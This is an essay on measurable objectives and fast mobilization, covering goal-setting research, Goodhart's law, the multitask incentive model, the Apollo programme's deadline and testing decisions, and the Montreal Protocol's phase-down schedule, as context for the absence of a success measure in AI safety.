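# Measurable objectives and fast mobilization: Apollo, the Montreal Protocol, Operation Warp Speed and the search for a success measure in AI safety

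## What a measurable objective is and how it could speed up collective work

A measurable objective is a goal with a defined measure, a target level and a deadline, so that outsiders can tell whether it was met. Governments and companies set such objectives for work that needs many organizations at once, from space flight to vaccination. Psychologists, economists and public policy researchers have studied when these objectives raise performance and when they distort it.

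AI safety has no agreed measurable objective. The field tries to stop people from misusing AI systems to do serious harm, such as building weapons or breaking into computer networks. It also tries to keep people in control of AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend.

In the early 1960s, President John F. Kennedy said that the United States should put a man on the Moon and bring him home alive before 1970, as Inside Science recounts in *What Makes a Modern ‘Moonshot’ Successful?* (2019). Anyone could check whether that goal had been met on time. An outsider couldn't do the same for "make AI safe", because it doesn't specify which systems must be safe, how safe they must be, by what date, or who would decide that the job was done.

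### The parts of an objective

A complete objective has five parts: a quantity, a level, a date, a responsible party and an independent judge of whether the objective has been met. Suppose a city promises that its water company will bring lead in tap water below 5 micrograms per litre by the end of 2030, and that a university laboratory will take the samples. Without the level, any small drop counts as success. Without the date, the company can delay indefinitely without missing the target. If the city names no responsible party, the company and the landlords can each wait for the other to replace their pipes. And if the company does its own sampling, it can choose taps where it expects little lead.

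Kennedy's sentence contains only the quantity, the level and the date. It could leave out the rest because NASA, the US space agency, had the job, and the Soviet Union had a strong reason to expose a failure.

In the water example, parents care about an outcome, their children's health. Lead in the water is a proxy, something easier to measure that stands in for that outcome. The Moon landing mostly lacked this gap between outcome and measure because the landing was both Kennedy's goal and his test of success, although one could object that the deeper aim was to beat the Soviet Union and that the landing was a proxy for prestige.

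Objectives and thresholds come in several forms, and four of them recur in large public efforts:

- An endpoint is a single event or state that ends the task, such as a landing or zero cases of a disease.
- A phase-down schedule is a series of dated percentage cuts from a baseline year. Governments adopted one for ozone-destroying chemicals in the Montreal Protocol.
- A production target is an amount to deliver by a date, such as the 300 million vaccine doses that Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for Covid-19 vaccines, aimed for.
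- A trigger threshold is a level at which a duty begins. Some AI laws set one in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model.

A trigger threshold differs from the rest because reaching it is neither success nor failure. A developer whose model crosses it must complete new paperwork, and keeping a model below it does not in itself make anything safe.

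### Why a target might produce speed

One reason Kennedy gave in 1962 for choosing the Moon was that the goal would "serve to organize and measure the best of our energies and skills". The Federation of American Scientists' *The Science of Moonshots* opens with this line.

A shared target narrows arguments about priorities. Scientists can debate for years whether a telescope or a rocket is the better use of money, but once the goal is a landing by a fixed date, they only have to ask which project brings the landing closer. Separate teams can also plan backward from the date. If a launch must happen in December and assembly takes six months, the engine supplier can work out its June deadline without a committee. Legislators can defend a budget more easily when they can say what the money will buy. A slipped milestone is also visible while there is still time to respond, whereas a programme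 that aims at "progress" can drift unnoticed for a long time.

These mechanisms are plausible, but the evidence for them in large programmes is mostly case histories. The Human Genome Project's first director resigned in 1992, and the next arrived nearly a year later. The Federation of American Scientists says the project kept its momentum because its goals were clear and many institutions felt that they owned it. That is a reasonable reading of one case, but the federation wants more such projects, and there was no similar project with vague goals for comparison.

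Others think the goal gets too much credit. "What characterizes a moonshot is the resources, not the big goals," Matt Hourihan, who then followed research budgets for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, told Inside Science. Neal Lane, a science policy scholar at Rice University, said in the same article that the United States would not have gone to the Moon without the Cold War. On this view, alarm brought in the money that made the work fast, and the target mainly gave the effort a name.

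A clear target is not enough. The Human Brain Project set out to simulate the entire human brain on a computer, spent €1 billion over ten years, and ended in 2023 without doing so. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that a successful programme needs a clear "how" as well as a clear "what", and notes that critics of the brain project had said from the start that the technology did not exist. But critics of the Human Genome Project also said this at its launch, and they were right, so whether a programme has a clear "how" is easier to judge in hindsight than in advance. The genome project's managers first funded faster and cheaper ways to read DNA, a smaller technical problem on which they could measure progress.

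### Evidence from goal-setting research

Psychologists have tested the effect of targets much more directly, though on a smaller scale. In the standard experiment, researchers give one group a specific, difficult goal and tell another group to do its best at the same task. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who built the theory of goal setting on such experiments, reported in a 2002 review that specific, difficult goals raised performance by between 0.42 and 0.80 standard deviations across meta-analyses. At the lower figure, the average person with such a goal does better than about 66% of the people told to do their best, and at the higher figure, about 79%.

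The effect also appears outside the laboratory. In a 1978 field experiment, Lawrence Becker asked families to cut their electricity use by either 20% or 2%, and gave only some of them regular feedback on their consumption. The families with both the 20% goal and feedback used 13 to 15% less. They were the only group that saved significantly more than the families with no goal, which suggests that feedback mattered as much as the goal itself.

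Locke and Latham's conditions are that people must be committed to the goal, be able to reach it, and have no other goals that conflict with it. A national programme can easily violate all three. It also requires thousands of people in different organizations to cooperate, which the typical experiment does not. England's hospital waiting-time targets come closer to that scale.

In *Goals Gone Wild*, the best-known attack on this research, Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) accepted the main finding, that specific, challenging goals raise performance on the targeted task, but argued that managers and scholars had ignored the harm such goals do elsewhere. In one experiment they cited, students proofread a paragraph with both grammatical errors and glaring errors of content. Students told to do their best were more likely to fix both kinds than students given an explicit goal to correct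 either grammar or content. In another, participants picked stocks under a quantity goal and a quality goal, and when both goals were hard they sacrificed quality. Schweitzer and two co-authors also found that people with a specific, challenging goal misreported their results more often, especially when they had fallen just short.

The same review also found that a performance goal can get in the way of learning on complex tasks, as happened in a simulation of air traffic control, because people who chase a score try fewer alternative approaches. This matters for any field that is still looking for its methods. Locke and Latham themselves recommend "learning goals" for complex tasks. Ordóñez and colleagues reply that managers may struggle to tell when a task is complex enough to need a learning goal, and then have to set that goal at the right level.

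Their corporate cases are weaker evidence. The most famous is the Ford Pinto, which Ford's management wanted under 2,000 pounds and under $2,000, in time for 1970. Ford met the goals and skipped safety checks, and the car could catch fire when another vehicle hit it. The authors picked this case because it went wrong, and a collection of such cases cannot show how often goals cause harm. Locke and Latham made much the same complaint in a reply, alleging that the authors relied on anecdotes and that their scholarship was poor, as CBS News reported in *When Academics Go Wild*. The authors answered, in *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild*, that goals have benefits and systematic harms and that managers should prescribe them with care, like a potent drug.

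The critics' best point is that most goal-setting experiments used simple tasks with one obvious score, such as the number of anagrams solved. An experimenter who records only the score for which the goal was set will see the gain but miss anything participants neglected in order to achieve it.

### How a target can mislead

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, observed in the context of monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once the authorities use them for control. The general version, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once somebody makes it a target. For example, a university that has never rewarded the number of published articles may find that its best researchers publish the most. If it then grants tenure by counting articles, researchers have a reason to split one good paper into four.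 Such gaming raises the count without improving the research, so the count no longer identifies the best researchers.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, mention a teacher in South Carolina who cheated by giving her pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating. Their main result is that when a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them, a strong reward for the measured part draws effort away from the rest. This is more troubling than cheating because it can happen even when everyone is honest and the measure is accurate.

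An invented example shows how. An inspector divides her working days between visiting restaurants, which her office counts, and making sure they repair the faults she found, which it does not count. Neither is worth anything without the other, so let the value of her month be the days spent on visits multiplied by the days spent on repairs. With no bonus for visits, she spends six days on each. Each increase in the bonus adds two days of visits, one taken from her free time and one from repairs.

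| Bonus for visits | Days on visits (counted) | Days on repairs (not counted) | Total days worked | Value to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 12 | 36 |
| Small | 8 | 5 | 13 | 40 |
| Medium | 10 | 4 | 14 | 40 |
| Large | 12 | 3 | 15 | 36 |
| Very large | 14 | 2 | 16 | 28 |

A small bonus helps, because the inspector works more and still makes sure that most repairs are done. With the large bonus, she makes twice as many visits, but the value to the public is the same as at the start. With the very large bonus, visits rise by 133% and value falls by 22%. An official who sees only the number of visits would consider each increase in the bonus an improvement.

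Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best size of the bonus. Write $B_1$ and $B_2$ for the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. $C_{12}$ is the amount by which effort on one task makes effort on the other more costly to the worker, and $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ show how quickly each task becomes more costly as the worker does more of it. With $r$ for the worker's dislike of risk and $\sigma^2$ for the random error in the measure, the best bonus per unit of measured performance is

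$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

When the two tasks compete for the worker's time, $C_{12}$ is positive, and the bonus should shrink as the unmeasured task grows more important. It can fall to zero even if the measure is perfectly accurate ($\sigma^2 = 0$). When the tasks support each other, $C_{12}$ is negative, and the same formula gives a larger bonus. Whether a target does harm therefore depends a good deal on whether the unmeasured work competes with the measured work or supports it.

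Holmstrom and Milgrom's starkest case is a builder who remodels a house. The owner can measure the finishing date but not the builder's care, and a job done with no care is worthless. They assume that the builder is content to work a certain number of hours for a flat fee and will divide them as the owner asks. Any bonus for early completion, however small, then makes the builder focus only on speed, so the best contract contains no bonus. They use this to explain why such bonuses are rare in home remodelling but common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality. One remedy is therefore to monitor quality better. Another is to split the work, giving one person the tasks that are easy to measure and another, on a flat wage, the rest.

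The model is about pay, while a public target usually works through budgets, careers and reputation. The mechanism still applies wherever the same people must do both work that is measured and work that isn't.

### Which problems suit a target

The economist Richard Nelson asked in *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977) why a nation that could land people on the Moon could not fix its poorest city districts. He thought a large part of the problem was a lack of knowledge, not just the lack of will that people commonly blamed. Engineers knew roughly how to build a Moon rocket, but nobody knew nearly as well how to teach every poor child to read.

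Three decades later, Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz, a science policy scholar at Arizona State University, turned the question into three rules for judging when a technical programme can solve a social problem. They published the rules in *Nature* in December 2008, and ASU News summarized them in *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*. First, the technology must itself contain most of the link between cause and effect. A vaccine does, so it works reliably even in a badly run health system. Second, people must be able to assess the results by "relatively unambiguous or uncontroversial criteria". Third, research helps most when it improves a standardized technical core that already exists, as two centuries of work on vaccines did.

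The second rule matters most for measurable objectives. Sarewitz and Nelson's reason for it is that when the benefit is plain, doctors, parents, school districts, insurers, manufacturers and regulators can all act on it without first agreeing on a theory. Reading instruction lacks this advantage. Researchers have produced many methods, but none has won lasting acceptance, and Sarewitz and Nelson see no compelling evidence that teaching has become more effective even over a century.

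Clear criteria do not remove disagreement. People have opposed vaccines on moral and practical grounds since vaccines were first used, and Pielke adds in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix* that people can understand what a technology does and still disagree about its costs and benefits. The rules are also loose, and Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz, who studied them formally, propose using them to screen technologies within a wider process of choice. That limited role seems appropriate.

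At first glance, AI safety resembles teaching reading more than vaccination. Researchers dispute what would show that a powerful model is safe, and they have no standard technique comparable to a vaccine. For such problems, Sarewitz and Nelson advise governments to fund research as a source of basic knowledge and not to present it as likely to solve the problem in the short or medium term.

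## The Apollo programme: a landing before 1970

Project Apollo, the American programme that put twelve people on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, was far better suited to a target than reading instruction is. It was close to an ideal case under Sarewitz and Nelson's rules, because engineers already had rockets to improve on and nobody could mistake a failed landing for a successful one. President Kennedy announced the goal of a Moon landing before 1970 on 25 May 1961, when the United States had 15 minutes of experience in human spaceflight. Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969, five months before the deadline.

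### How Kennedy chose the goal

NASA's planners wanted a Moon landing before Kennedy did. They made it their long-term goal in 1959, and in 1960 they asked President Eisenhower for permission to start on a spacecraft, as the political scientist John Logsdon recounts in *The Apollo Decision and Its Lessons for Policy-Makers* (1970). Eisenhower's science advisers estimated that a landing would cost $34 to $46 billion, and he refused. By the end of February 1961, a NASA group under George Low had concluded that a landing by 1967 was feasible. Kennedy, by then president, put off a decision in March because he wanted to see some successful flights in Project Mercury, the first American programme to send people into space, before he funded a second.

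On 12 April the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth. Kennedy told reporters that day that he hoped to find other areas where the United States could be first. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, said Kennedy would have preferred a feat useful on Earth, such as desalinating seawater, but they could think of nothing as dramatic and convincing as space. Five days after Gagarin's flight, US-trained Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose forces defeated them within three days. Logsdon found no meeting in which anyone linked the invasion to the space programme. But Wiesner thought the defeat had put Kennedy in a mood to "run harder", and the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said the president might have taken longer to decide if the invasion had succeeded.

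On 20 April Kennedy asked Vice President Lyndon Johnson to find a space project with "dramatic results in which we could win". He suggested a laboratory in space, a trip around the Moon, an unmanned Moon landing, and a crewed trip to the Moon and back. The Soviet Union had more powerful rockets, so it was likely to win any contest that existing rockets could decide. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun told Johnson that a crewed landing needed about ten times the performance of the Soviet rockets. Both countries would have to build a new rocket for this harder goal, which gave the United States a better chance of winning.

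NASA told Johnson that a landing was possible in 1967. Low's study supported that date, but American Spacecraft's *The NASA Position* cites an interview with Robert Seamans, then NASA's third-ranking official, as evidence of another motive for choosing it: 1967 was the fiftieth anniversary of the Russian Revolution, and American leaders expected the Soviets to mark it with something spectacular in space. James Webb, the head of NASA, knew how often its schedules slipped. He suggested that Kennedy promise a landing by the end of the decade, which gave the agency two more years, and the White House agreed.

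NASA kept 1967 as its internal target for the landing and a later date as its public deadline. Its deputy head, Hugh Dryden, told Kennedy why in November 1962, according to the *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House*. Mercury's managers had planned on 18 to 24 months but needed 39, because they could not foresee a structural weakness in the rocket or a fault in its guidance system. Dryden wanted a tight schedule inside the agency "for purposes of keeping the pressure on" but no public commitment to 1967.

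Kennedy had not fully committed to a race. Four days before the speech, his brother Robert privately told a Soviet military intelligence officer that the president wanted an agreement on space cooperation, as Garber recounts in *Multiple Means to an End*. Kennedy raised the idea of a joint mission with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in Vienna in early June, but Khrushchev was not interested.

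### Choosing a route and testing the rocket

Before May 1961 NASA had listened to many ideas for reaching the Moon but had no pressing need to choose among them, according to American Spacecraft's *Contending Modes*. The deadline made the choice urgent. In direct ascent, which seemed the simplest route, an enormous new rocket called Nova would send one large ship straight to the lunar surface and back. In Earth-orbit rendezvous, several smaller Saturn rockets would launch the ship and its fuel separately, and the parts would meet in Earth orbit. In lunar-orbit rendezvous, a single Saturn would send a mother ship and a small lander to the Moon. Two of the three astronauts would go down in the lander, then fly back up to the mother ship for the trip home.

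John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley research centre, campaigned for lunar-orbit rendezvous, saying he would rather land 7,000 pounds on the Moon than 150,000. His colleagues objected that nobody had yet joined two spacecraft even in Earth orbit, where a crew in trouble could come home. If the manoeuvre failed at the Moon, the astronauts would die. One committee ranked his idea next to last in June 1961, and another refused to consider it. In November he asked "Do we want to get to the moon or not?" in a letter to Seamans that bypassed his superiors.

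By early 1962 von Braun and others thought Nova, the rocket needed for direct ascent, was too much to develop within the decade, which made the deadline an argument against that route. The spacecraft's designers in Houston also could not work out how a crew would steer such a large ship down to the surface, a problem that a separate lander solved. Even so, Dryden told Congress in April 1962 that NASA was betting on Earth-orbit rendezvous with two Saturns. Von Braun, whose own centre had favoured that route, switched his support to Houbolt's lunar-orbit rendezvous in June, and NASA announced the choice in July. Its managers expected lunar-orbit rendezvous to bring the landing forward by "some months" compared with the other routes and to cost 10 to 15% less. That forecast cannot be checked, because NASA never built the alternatives.

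The deadline had a larger effect on testing. George Mueller took charge of human spaceflight in 1963 and calculated that, at the current pace, the first landing might not come until 1971. Engineers normally tested a large rocket in steps. They flew the first stage with dummy stages on top, then added working stages one at a time so they could trace a failure to the newest part. Mueller ordered "all-up" testing, in which every stage of the Saturn V, the Moon rocket, would be live on its first flight. According to NASA's *Background and Analysis* of the November 1962 meeting, he cut the planned uncrewed Saturn V flights from six to three, of which NASA flew two, and dropped the crewed flights of the smaller Saturn I. The landing came about two years earlier than the 1971 forecast. All-up testing probably deserves much of the credit, though not necessarily all, since the forecast may have been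 wrong.

The first Saturn V flew well in November 1967. The second, in April 1968, shook violently, lost two of the five engines on its second stage, and failed to restart its third. "With three engines out, we just cannot go to the Moon," von Braun said, as NASA's *55 Years Ago* reports. Twenty-three days after that flight, Webb approved a plan to put astronauts on the next Saturn V instead of flying a third uncrewed test, provided engineers fixed the faults first. More than 1,000 people worked on the vibration, and engineers tested the repairs by firing the stages on the ground. In December 1968 that rocket carried the crew of Apollo 8 around the Moon, though we can infer little about the size of the risk from one successful flight.

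The lunar module, the small lander that Houbolt's route required, determined the landing date, and none capable of landing was ready until the summer of 1969. According to NASA's analysis, more money would not have produced one sooner, because technical problems, not a lack of staff, held up its designers. NASA could not hire a company to build the module until it had chosen the route, and Grumman won the contract in November 1962, a year after North American Aviation won the one for the main spacecraft. An earlier choice of route might have saved more time than a larger budget.

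### What the programme cost

Congress gave NASA ten times as much money in 1965 as in 1960.

| Fiscal year | 1960 | 1961 | 1962 | 1963 | 1964 | 1965 | 1966 | 1967 | 1968 | 1969 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA budget, billions of dollars | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* puts the peak of NASA's spending at 5.3% of the federal budget, in 1965. The government's tables of actual spending show a lower peak of about 4.4%, in 1966. Apollo itself cost nearly $20 billion. Between 1960 and the mid-1960s, NASA's staff grew from 10,000 to 36,000, and its contractors' workforce grew from 36,500 to 376,700.

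The budget peaked about four years before the landing, while NASA was still building test stands, launch pads and factories. Webb had expected Congress to lose interest, so he had raised the early cost estimates as far as he could. This gave him a reserve of money as well as time, so NASA could still finish when it received less than it asked for in the second half of the decade.

### Kennedy's landing and Webb's "preeminence"

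Kennedy called the November 1962 meeting to decide whether to ask Congress for more than $400 million in extra funds. Brainerd Holmes, who then ran human spaceflight, believed the money could bring the internal date for the landing forward from October to May 1967. Webb doubted it would save much time. Seamans added that if a crash programme ran into trouble, its managers could need longer to fix the problems than if they had worked at a steadier pace.

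Kennedy then asked Webb whether he thought the landing was NASA's top priority. "No, sir, I do not," Webb answered, saying it was one of several. Kennedy told him that the other programmes could wait six or nine months and that everything NASA did should help it reach the Moon before the Russians. Webb asked why the aim could not be "preeminence in space". Kennedy replied that the government had been claiming preeminence for five years and nobody believed it. He gave the example of a particle accelerator at Stanford University that had cost $125 million. Everyone told him it made the country first in the world, but the public had never heard of it, and he himself could not remember what kind of instrument it was.

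Kennedy complained that outsiders could not check a claim to preeminence in space. The Soviet Union had the larger rockets and the United States had launched two or three times as many satellites, so each could claim to lead by picking its own measure. Neither could do this if the measure was a Moon landing. Kennedy could also use the landing to set budget priorities, funding whatever was essential to it first and treating the rest as secondary. Preeminence could not set priorities this way, because almost any space project seems to contribute to it. In a letter to Kennedy on 30 November, which NASA has published, Webb said that preeminence required science "on a broad front", steadily better technology and reliable operations, and he also defended weather satellites, university research and international projects.

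Still, Webb had good reasons for resisting. Nobody yet knew whether people could survive weightlessness for long enough, or whether a lander would sink into the lunar surface. Wiesner, who thought science for the landing should come first and other science could wait, admitted they were making "the wildest guesses" about how to land. Some projects outside Apollo also turned out to help it. Engineers building Centaur, a rocket stage for robotic probes, learned to handle liquid hydrogen, the fuel the Saturn V's upper stages later used. Webb also feared that contractors would exploit a presidential order to put speed first. McDonnell, which built the Gemini spacecraft, wanted to spend $25 million a month, but Webb had allowed it $16 million.

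According to the letter, the landing programme already took three-quarters of NASA's budget. The agency's other major hardware and flight projects and its university programme together cost $400 million in 1963, the same amount that human spaceflight was short. NASA could have tried to cover the gap by cancelling every planetary and astronomical flight and all its weather and communications satellites. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this kind of pressure on work that isn't measured. Webb's vague goal of preeminence gave him a way to defend that work, and he largely persuaded Kennedy. Kennedy added no money, did not change the schedule and by the summer of 1963 was speaking publicly of preeminence himself.

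The tape also supports the view that the landing was a proxy for prestige. Kennedy said that he was "not that interested in space". Lit Hub's *The Political Drama That Almost Grounded Project Apollo* takes him to mean mainly space science, which fits the argument he was having with Webb. But he also said that only the hope of beating the Soviets could justify so much spending. The landing worked well as a proxy because other countries could see it for themselves and, as Logsdon later wrote, many admired the United States for it.

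### The fire and what NASA left behind

On 27 January 1967 a fire broke out in the Apollo 1 spacecraft during a launch rehearsal and killed the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee. The review board was not independent, because NASA appointed it and made the director of its own Langley centre the chairman, but its report was harsh. The board could not identify the exact source of ignition but thought an electrical arc was the most likely one. The sealed cabin contained pure oxygen and a large amount of flammable material, and the crew would have needed at least 90 seconds to open the hatch. Fire and rescue teams were not present because nobody had classified the test as hazardous. The board also criticized the design, workmanship and quality control. North American had delivered the spacecraft with 113 significant engineering orders not yet carried out.

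Unfinished work of that kind suggests a programme in a hurry, but it does not prove that the deadline caused the fire. NASA had already used pure oxygen in Mercury, a programme it planned before anyone set a date for the Moon landing. The deadline more plausibly made it harder to stop and question a practice that had worked so far.

No American flew in space again until Apollo 7 in October 1968, more than 20 months after the fire and almost two years after the last Gemini flight. In the meantime, NASA rebuilt the spacecraft with a quick-opening hatch and fewer flammable materials. According to NASA's analysis, the fire delayed the overall schedule by more than a year. The delay to the landing itself may have been shorter, since the lunar module was not ready until 1969 anyway. Webb's two extra years mattered because the same landing would have counted as a public failure if Kennedy had promised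 it for 1967.

Once Apollo 11 had met the goal, NASA no longer had an agreed reason to keep flying to the Moon. It cancelled three planned landings in 1970, and the last crew left the lunar surface in December 1972. It had bought fifteen Saturn V rockets and flew thirteen. The nuclear rocket that NASA had added to the package in 1961 never flew, and the government ended that project in 1973. Logsdon, who still thinks Kennedy judged wisely, concedes that Apollo's equipment may have been too large and expensive for regular use afterwards. Lunar-orbit rendezvous suited short visits to the Moon, but NASA would probably have learned more from Earth-orbit rendezvous about assembling and refuelling ships near Earth, a skill with many other uses.

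### How much of the speed came from the target

Within a year of the first landing, commentators were proposing to solve other national problems in the same way. Logsdon's 1970 paper set out four conditions under which that could work. Leaders must know when they decide that the objective is very likely to be technically feasible. The public debate must have gone on long enough to show who supports the objective and who opposes it. A crisis or some other dramatic occasion must make action politically possible. The people in power must favour large government programmes and have the skill to pick the right moment. Anyone who proposes an Apollo-style programme for AI safety would struggle to meet the first condition.

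The events of early 1961 suggest that alarm and money, more than a clear objective, set the Apollo programme in motion. In February NASA already had the objective, a feasible date and a name for the project, but it could not begin because neither Eisenhower nor Kennedy would fund it. Three months later the plan was the same, but Kennedy now wanted to respond to Yuri Gagarin's spaceflight.

Later presidents set goals in space without a comparable crisis. In 2004 George W. Bush told NASA to return astronauts to the Moon by 2020, a goal that was as easy to check as Kennedy's and allowed more time. But NASA's share of federal spending stayed below 1%, and his successor cancelled the programme in 2010. Logsdon (2019), in *John F. Kennedy and the Race to the Moon*, attributes the failure of this and two other presidential plans to a lack of political and budgetary support. These three plans are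 the closest thing to a comparison group for Apollo, and they are strong evidence against the idea that a clear, dated target produces speed by itself.

The best evidence that the target did matter comes from 1963, when the alarm was fading. American intelligence still had no firm evidence that the Soviet Union was trying to land anyone on the Moon, and the Soviet government had not yet decided to. That September, in a recording that JFK Library (2011) released, Kennedy told Webb he was worried about waning public support. Two days later, at the United Nations, he proposed a joint lunar mission with the Soviet Union. His administration seriously considered letting the date slip but decided against it. The embarrassment of breaking a public promise helps to explain why the programme continued after the alarm had faded. But Kennedy's assassination that November makes the promise's effect hard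 to judge, because Webb could afterwards present the landing as a tribute to him.

The target also changed engineering decisions in ways that money alone would not have. Without a deadline, a well-funded NASA could have kept developing Nova, or tested the Saturn V one stage at a time and landed in the 1970s. It chose the faster option both times because it had a date to meet. It seems most likely that alarm and money made Apollo possible, and that the target focused the money on one result and gave managers a reason to take risks they would otherwise have avoided. We can't tell from one programme how many years each of these factors saved.

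In 1970 Logsdon thought it was "not difficult" to find socially useful objectives that a government could reach by a set date with existing knowledge. Almost fifty years later he called such comments remarkably optimistic or remarkably naive, "probably both". He now argues that going to the Moon required no major technological innovation and no change in human behaviour, and that very few other public goals share those features. The American "War on Cancer", for example, needed both research breakthroughs and millions of people to stop smoking. He now considers Apollo an almost unique event from which governments can learn little.

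He is persuasive about the conditions but overstates the record when he writes that attempts at other large non-military programmes over the past forty years "have never been successful". The Human Genome Project, for example, began in 1990 without a Cold War crisis behind it and finished in 2003, two years ahead of schedule.

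## The Montreal Protocol: percentage cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that limits the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is another exception to Logsdon's claim about large non-military programmes. Governments agreed on a phase-down schedule and then tightened it several times. They had no agency like NASA to run the work, and no single event could end it. They have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty.

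Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the Sun's ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer and cataracts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy this ozone. Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators and insulating foam because the gases don't burn and are barely toxic. CFCs are so stable that they last for decades and drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

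### What the treaty counts

The negotiators limited the production and consumption of CFCs because governments could measure both. A small number of chemical companies made nearly all the gas, and customs officers could record what crossed a border. The Ozone Secretariat's text of the treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country's consumption is roughly the new gas that stays there for use. Emissions would have been the most natural measure, since only gas that escapes can harm the ozone layer, but CFCs leak from hundreds of millions of refrigerators and foam panels, often many years after purchase, and no government could meter that.

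Some gases do more damage than others, so each tonne is multiplied by the gas's ozone-depleting potential (ODP), the ozone loss caused by a kilogram of it relative to a kilogram of CFC-11. With $P_i$, $M_i$ and $X_i$ for a country's production, imports and exports of gas $i$, its consumption in ODP tonnes is

$$C = \sum_i \text{ODP}_i\,(P_i + M_i - X_i)$$

The treaty assigns CFC-11 and CFC-12 an ozone-depleting potential of 1, the solvent CFC-113 a value of 0.8, and halon 1301, a fire-extinguishing gas, a value of 10. Later research put CFC-12 somewhat below 1, but governments kept the original value so that old and new figures stayed comparable.

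An invented country shows the calculation. In 1986 it makes, buys and sells two gases, in these amounts:

| Gas | Produced (tonnes) | Imported | Exported | Consumed | ODP | ODP tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 8,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 1.0 | 6,000 |
| CFC-113 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.8 | 4,000 |
| Total | | | | 11,000 | | 10,000 |

After a 50% cut, the country may consume 5,000 ODP tonnes. It can halve its use of both chemicals or, if its electronics factories find another way to clean circuit boards, give up CFC-113 entirely and cut CFC-12 by only a sixth. The government can choose the cheapest cuts without asking permission. It can't offset extra halons with a cut in CFCs, because halons have a separate limit. A limit on production also stops it from making unlimited amounts for export.

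The treaty measured cuts against 1986 levels. That year was already over when governments signed the treaty in September 1987, so no country could inflate its baseline by using more of the chemicals. Developing countries received a later baseline, their average consumption from 1995 to 1997, which gave them some reason to use more in those years. The treaty limited this incentive by capping their baseline at 0.3 kilograms per person.

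The treaty clearly had four of the five parts of a complete objective, because each government was responsible for its own country's numbers. It was weaker on the fifth, an independent judge. Governments reported their own data to the secretariat, and the treaty gave nobody the power to inspect factories.

### A schedule that moved

The first version of the treaty required a 50% cut in CFCs, with no phase-out. The United States had initially proposed cuts of up to 95%, while the European Community, whose companies exported large amounts of CFCs, preferred to cap production. The 50% figure was a compromise rather than a scientific estimate of a safe level. The US Environmental Protection Agency calculated that the world needed a cut of about 85% just to stop chlorine in the atmosphere from rising.

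Governments then replaced the target twice in five years. The table gives the limits for the five CFCs in the original treaty.

| Schedule | Countries | Freeze | Cuts from the baseline | Phase-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Developed | July 1989 | 20% from July 1993, 50% from July 1998 | None |
| London, 1990 | Developed | Already in force | 20% from 1993, 50% from 1995, 85% from 1997 | 2000 |
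| Copenhagen, 1992 | Developed | Already in force | 75% from 1994 | 1996 |
| Later dates | Developing | July 1999 | 50% from 2005, 85% from 2007 | 2010 |

Copenhagen also set the first limits on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which many manufacturers were using as substitutes. The most common one, HCFC-22, has an ODP of 0.055, so a company that switched to it from CFC-12 cut its ODP tonnes by about 95%. Developed countries had to stop nearly all HCFC consumption by 2020, and developing countries have until 2030, with a small allowance for servicing old equipment until 2040.

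Article 2 of the treaty lets the parties change this schedule quickly. They can adjust the cuts for any gas already on the treaty's list, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a qualified majority vote. An adjustment binds every party about six months after formal notice, without new ratification by national parliaments. The United Nations handbook on the treaty records that the London and Copenhagen meetings both used this procedure. Some adjustments were small. In 1995, the *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* lowered one figure in the formula for HCFC consumption from 3.1% to 2.8%. Adding a new gas requires a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

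The parties based such changes on the work of expert panels, which must report at least every four years. One panel assesses the atmosphere. Another, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, reports which uses of a gas have a workable substitute and what the substitute costs. Many of its engineers came from companies that made or used the gases, which gave them a conflict of interest but also technical knowledge that diplomats lacked, such as whether a new refrigerant would corrode a compressor. The parties could exempt essential uses that had no substitute. These exemptions let patients with asthma keep their CFC inhalers for years after 1996, and let governments accept an early phase-out date without fearing that they would have to take the inhalers away.

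### Keeping countries in

A country that stayed outside the treaty could have made cheap CFCs and sold them to everyone else. The treaty removed most of this advantage by banning trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined. From 1993, a member that exported CFCs to an outsider could no longer subtract those exports when calculating its own consumption. The economist Scott Barrett argues that these rules were central to the treaty's success, since each new member made it more costly to stay outside. His argument is plausible but hard to prove, because almost every country joined and the rules were rarely tested.

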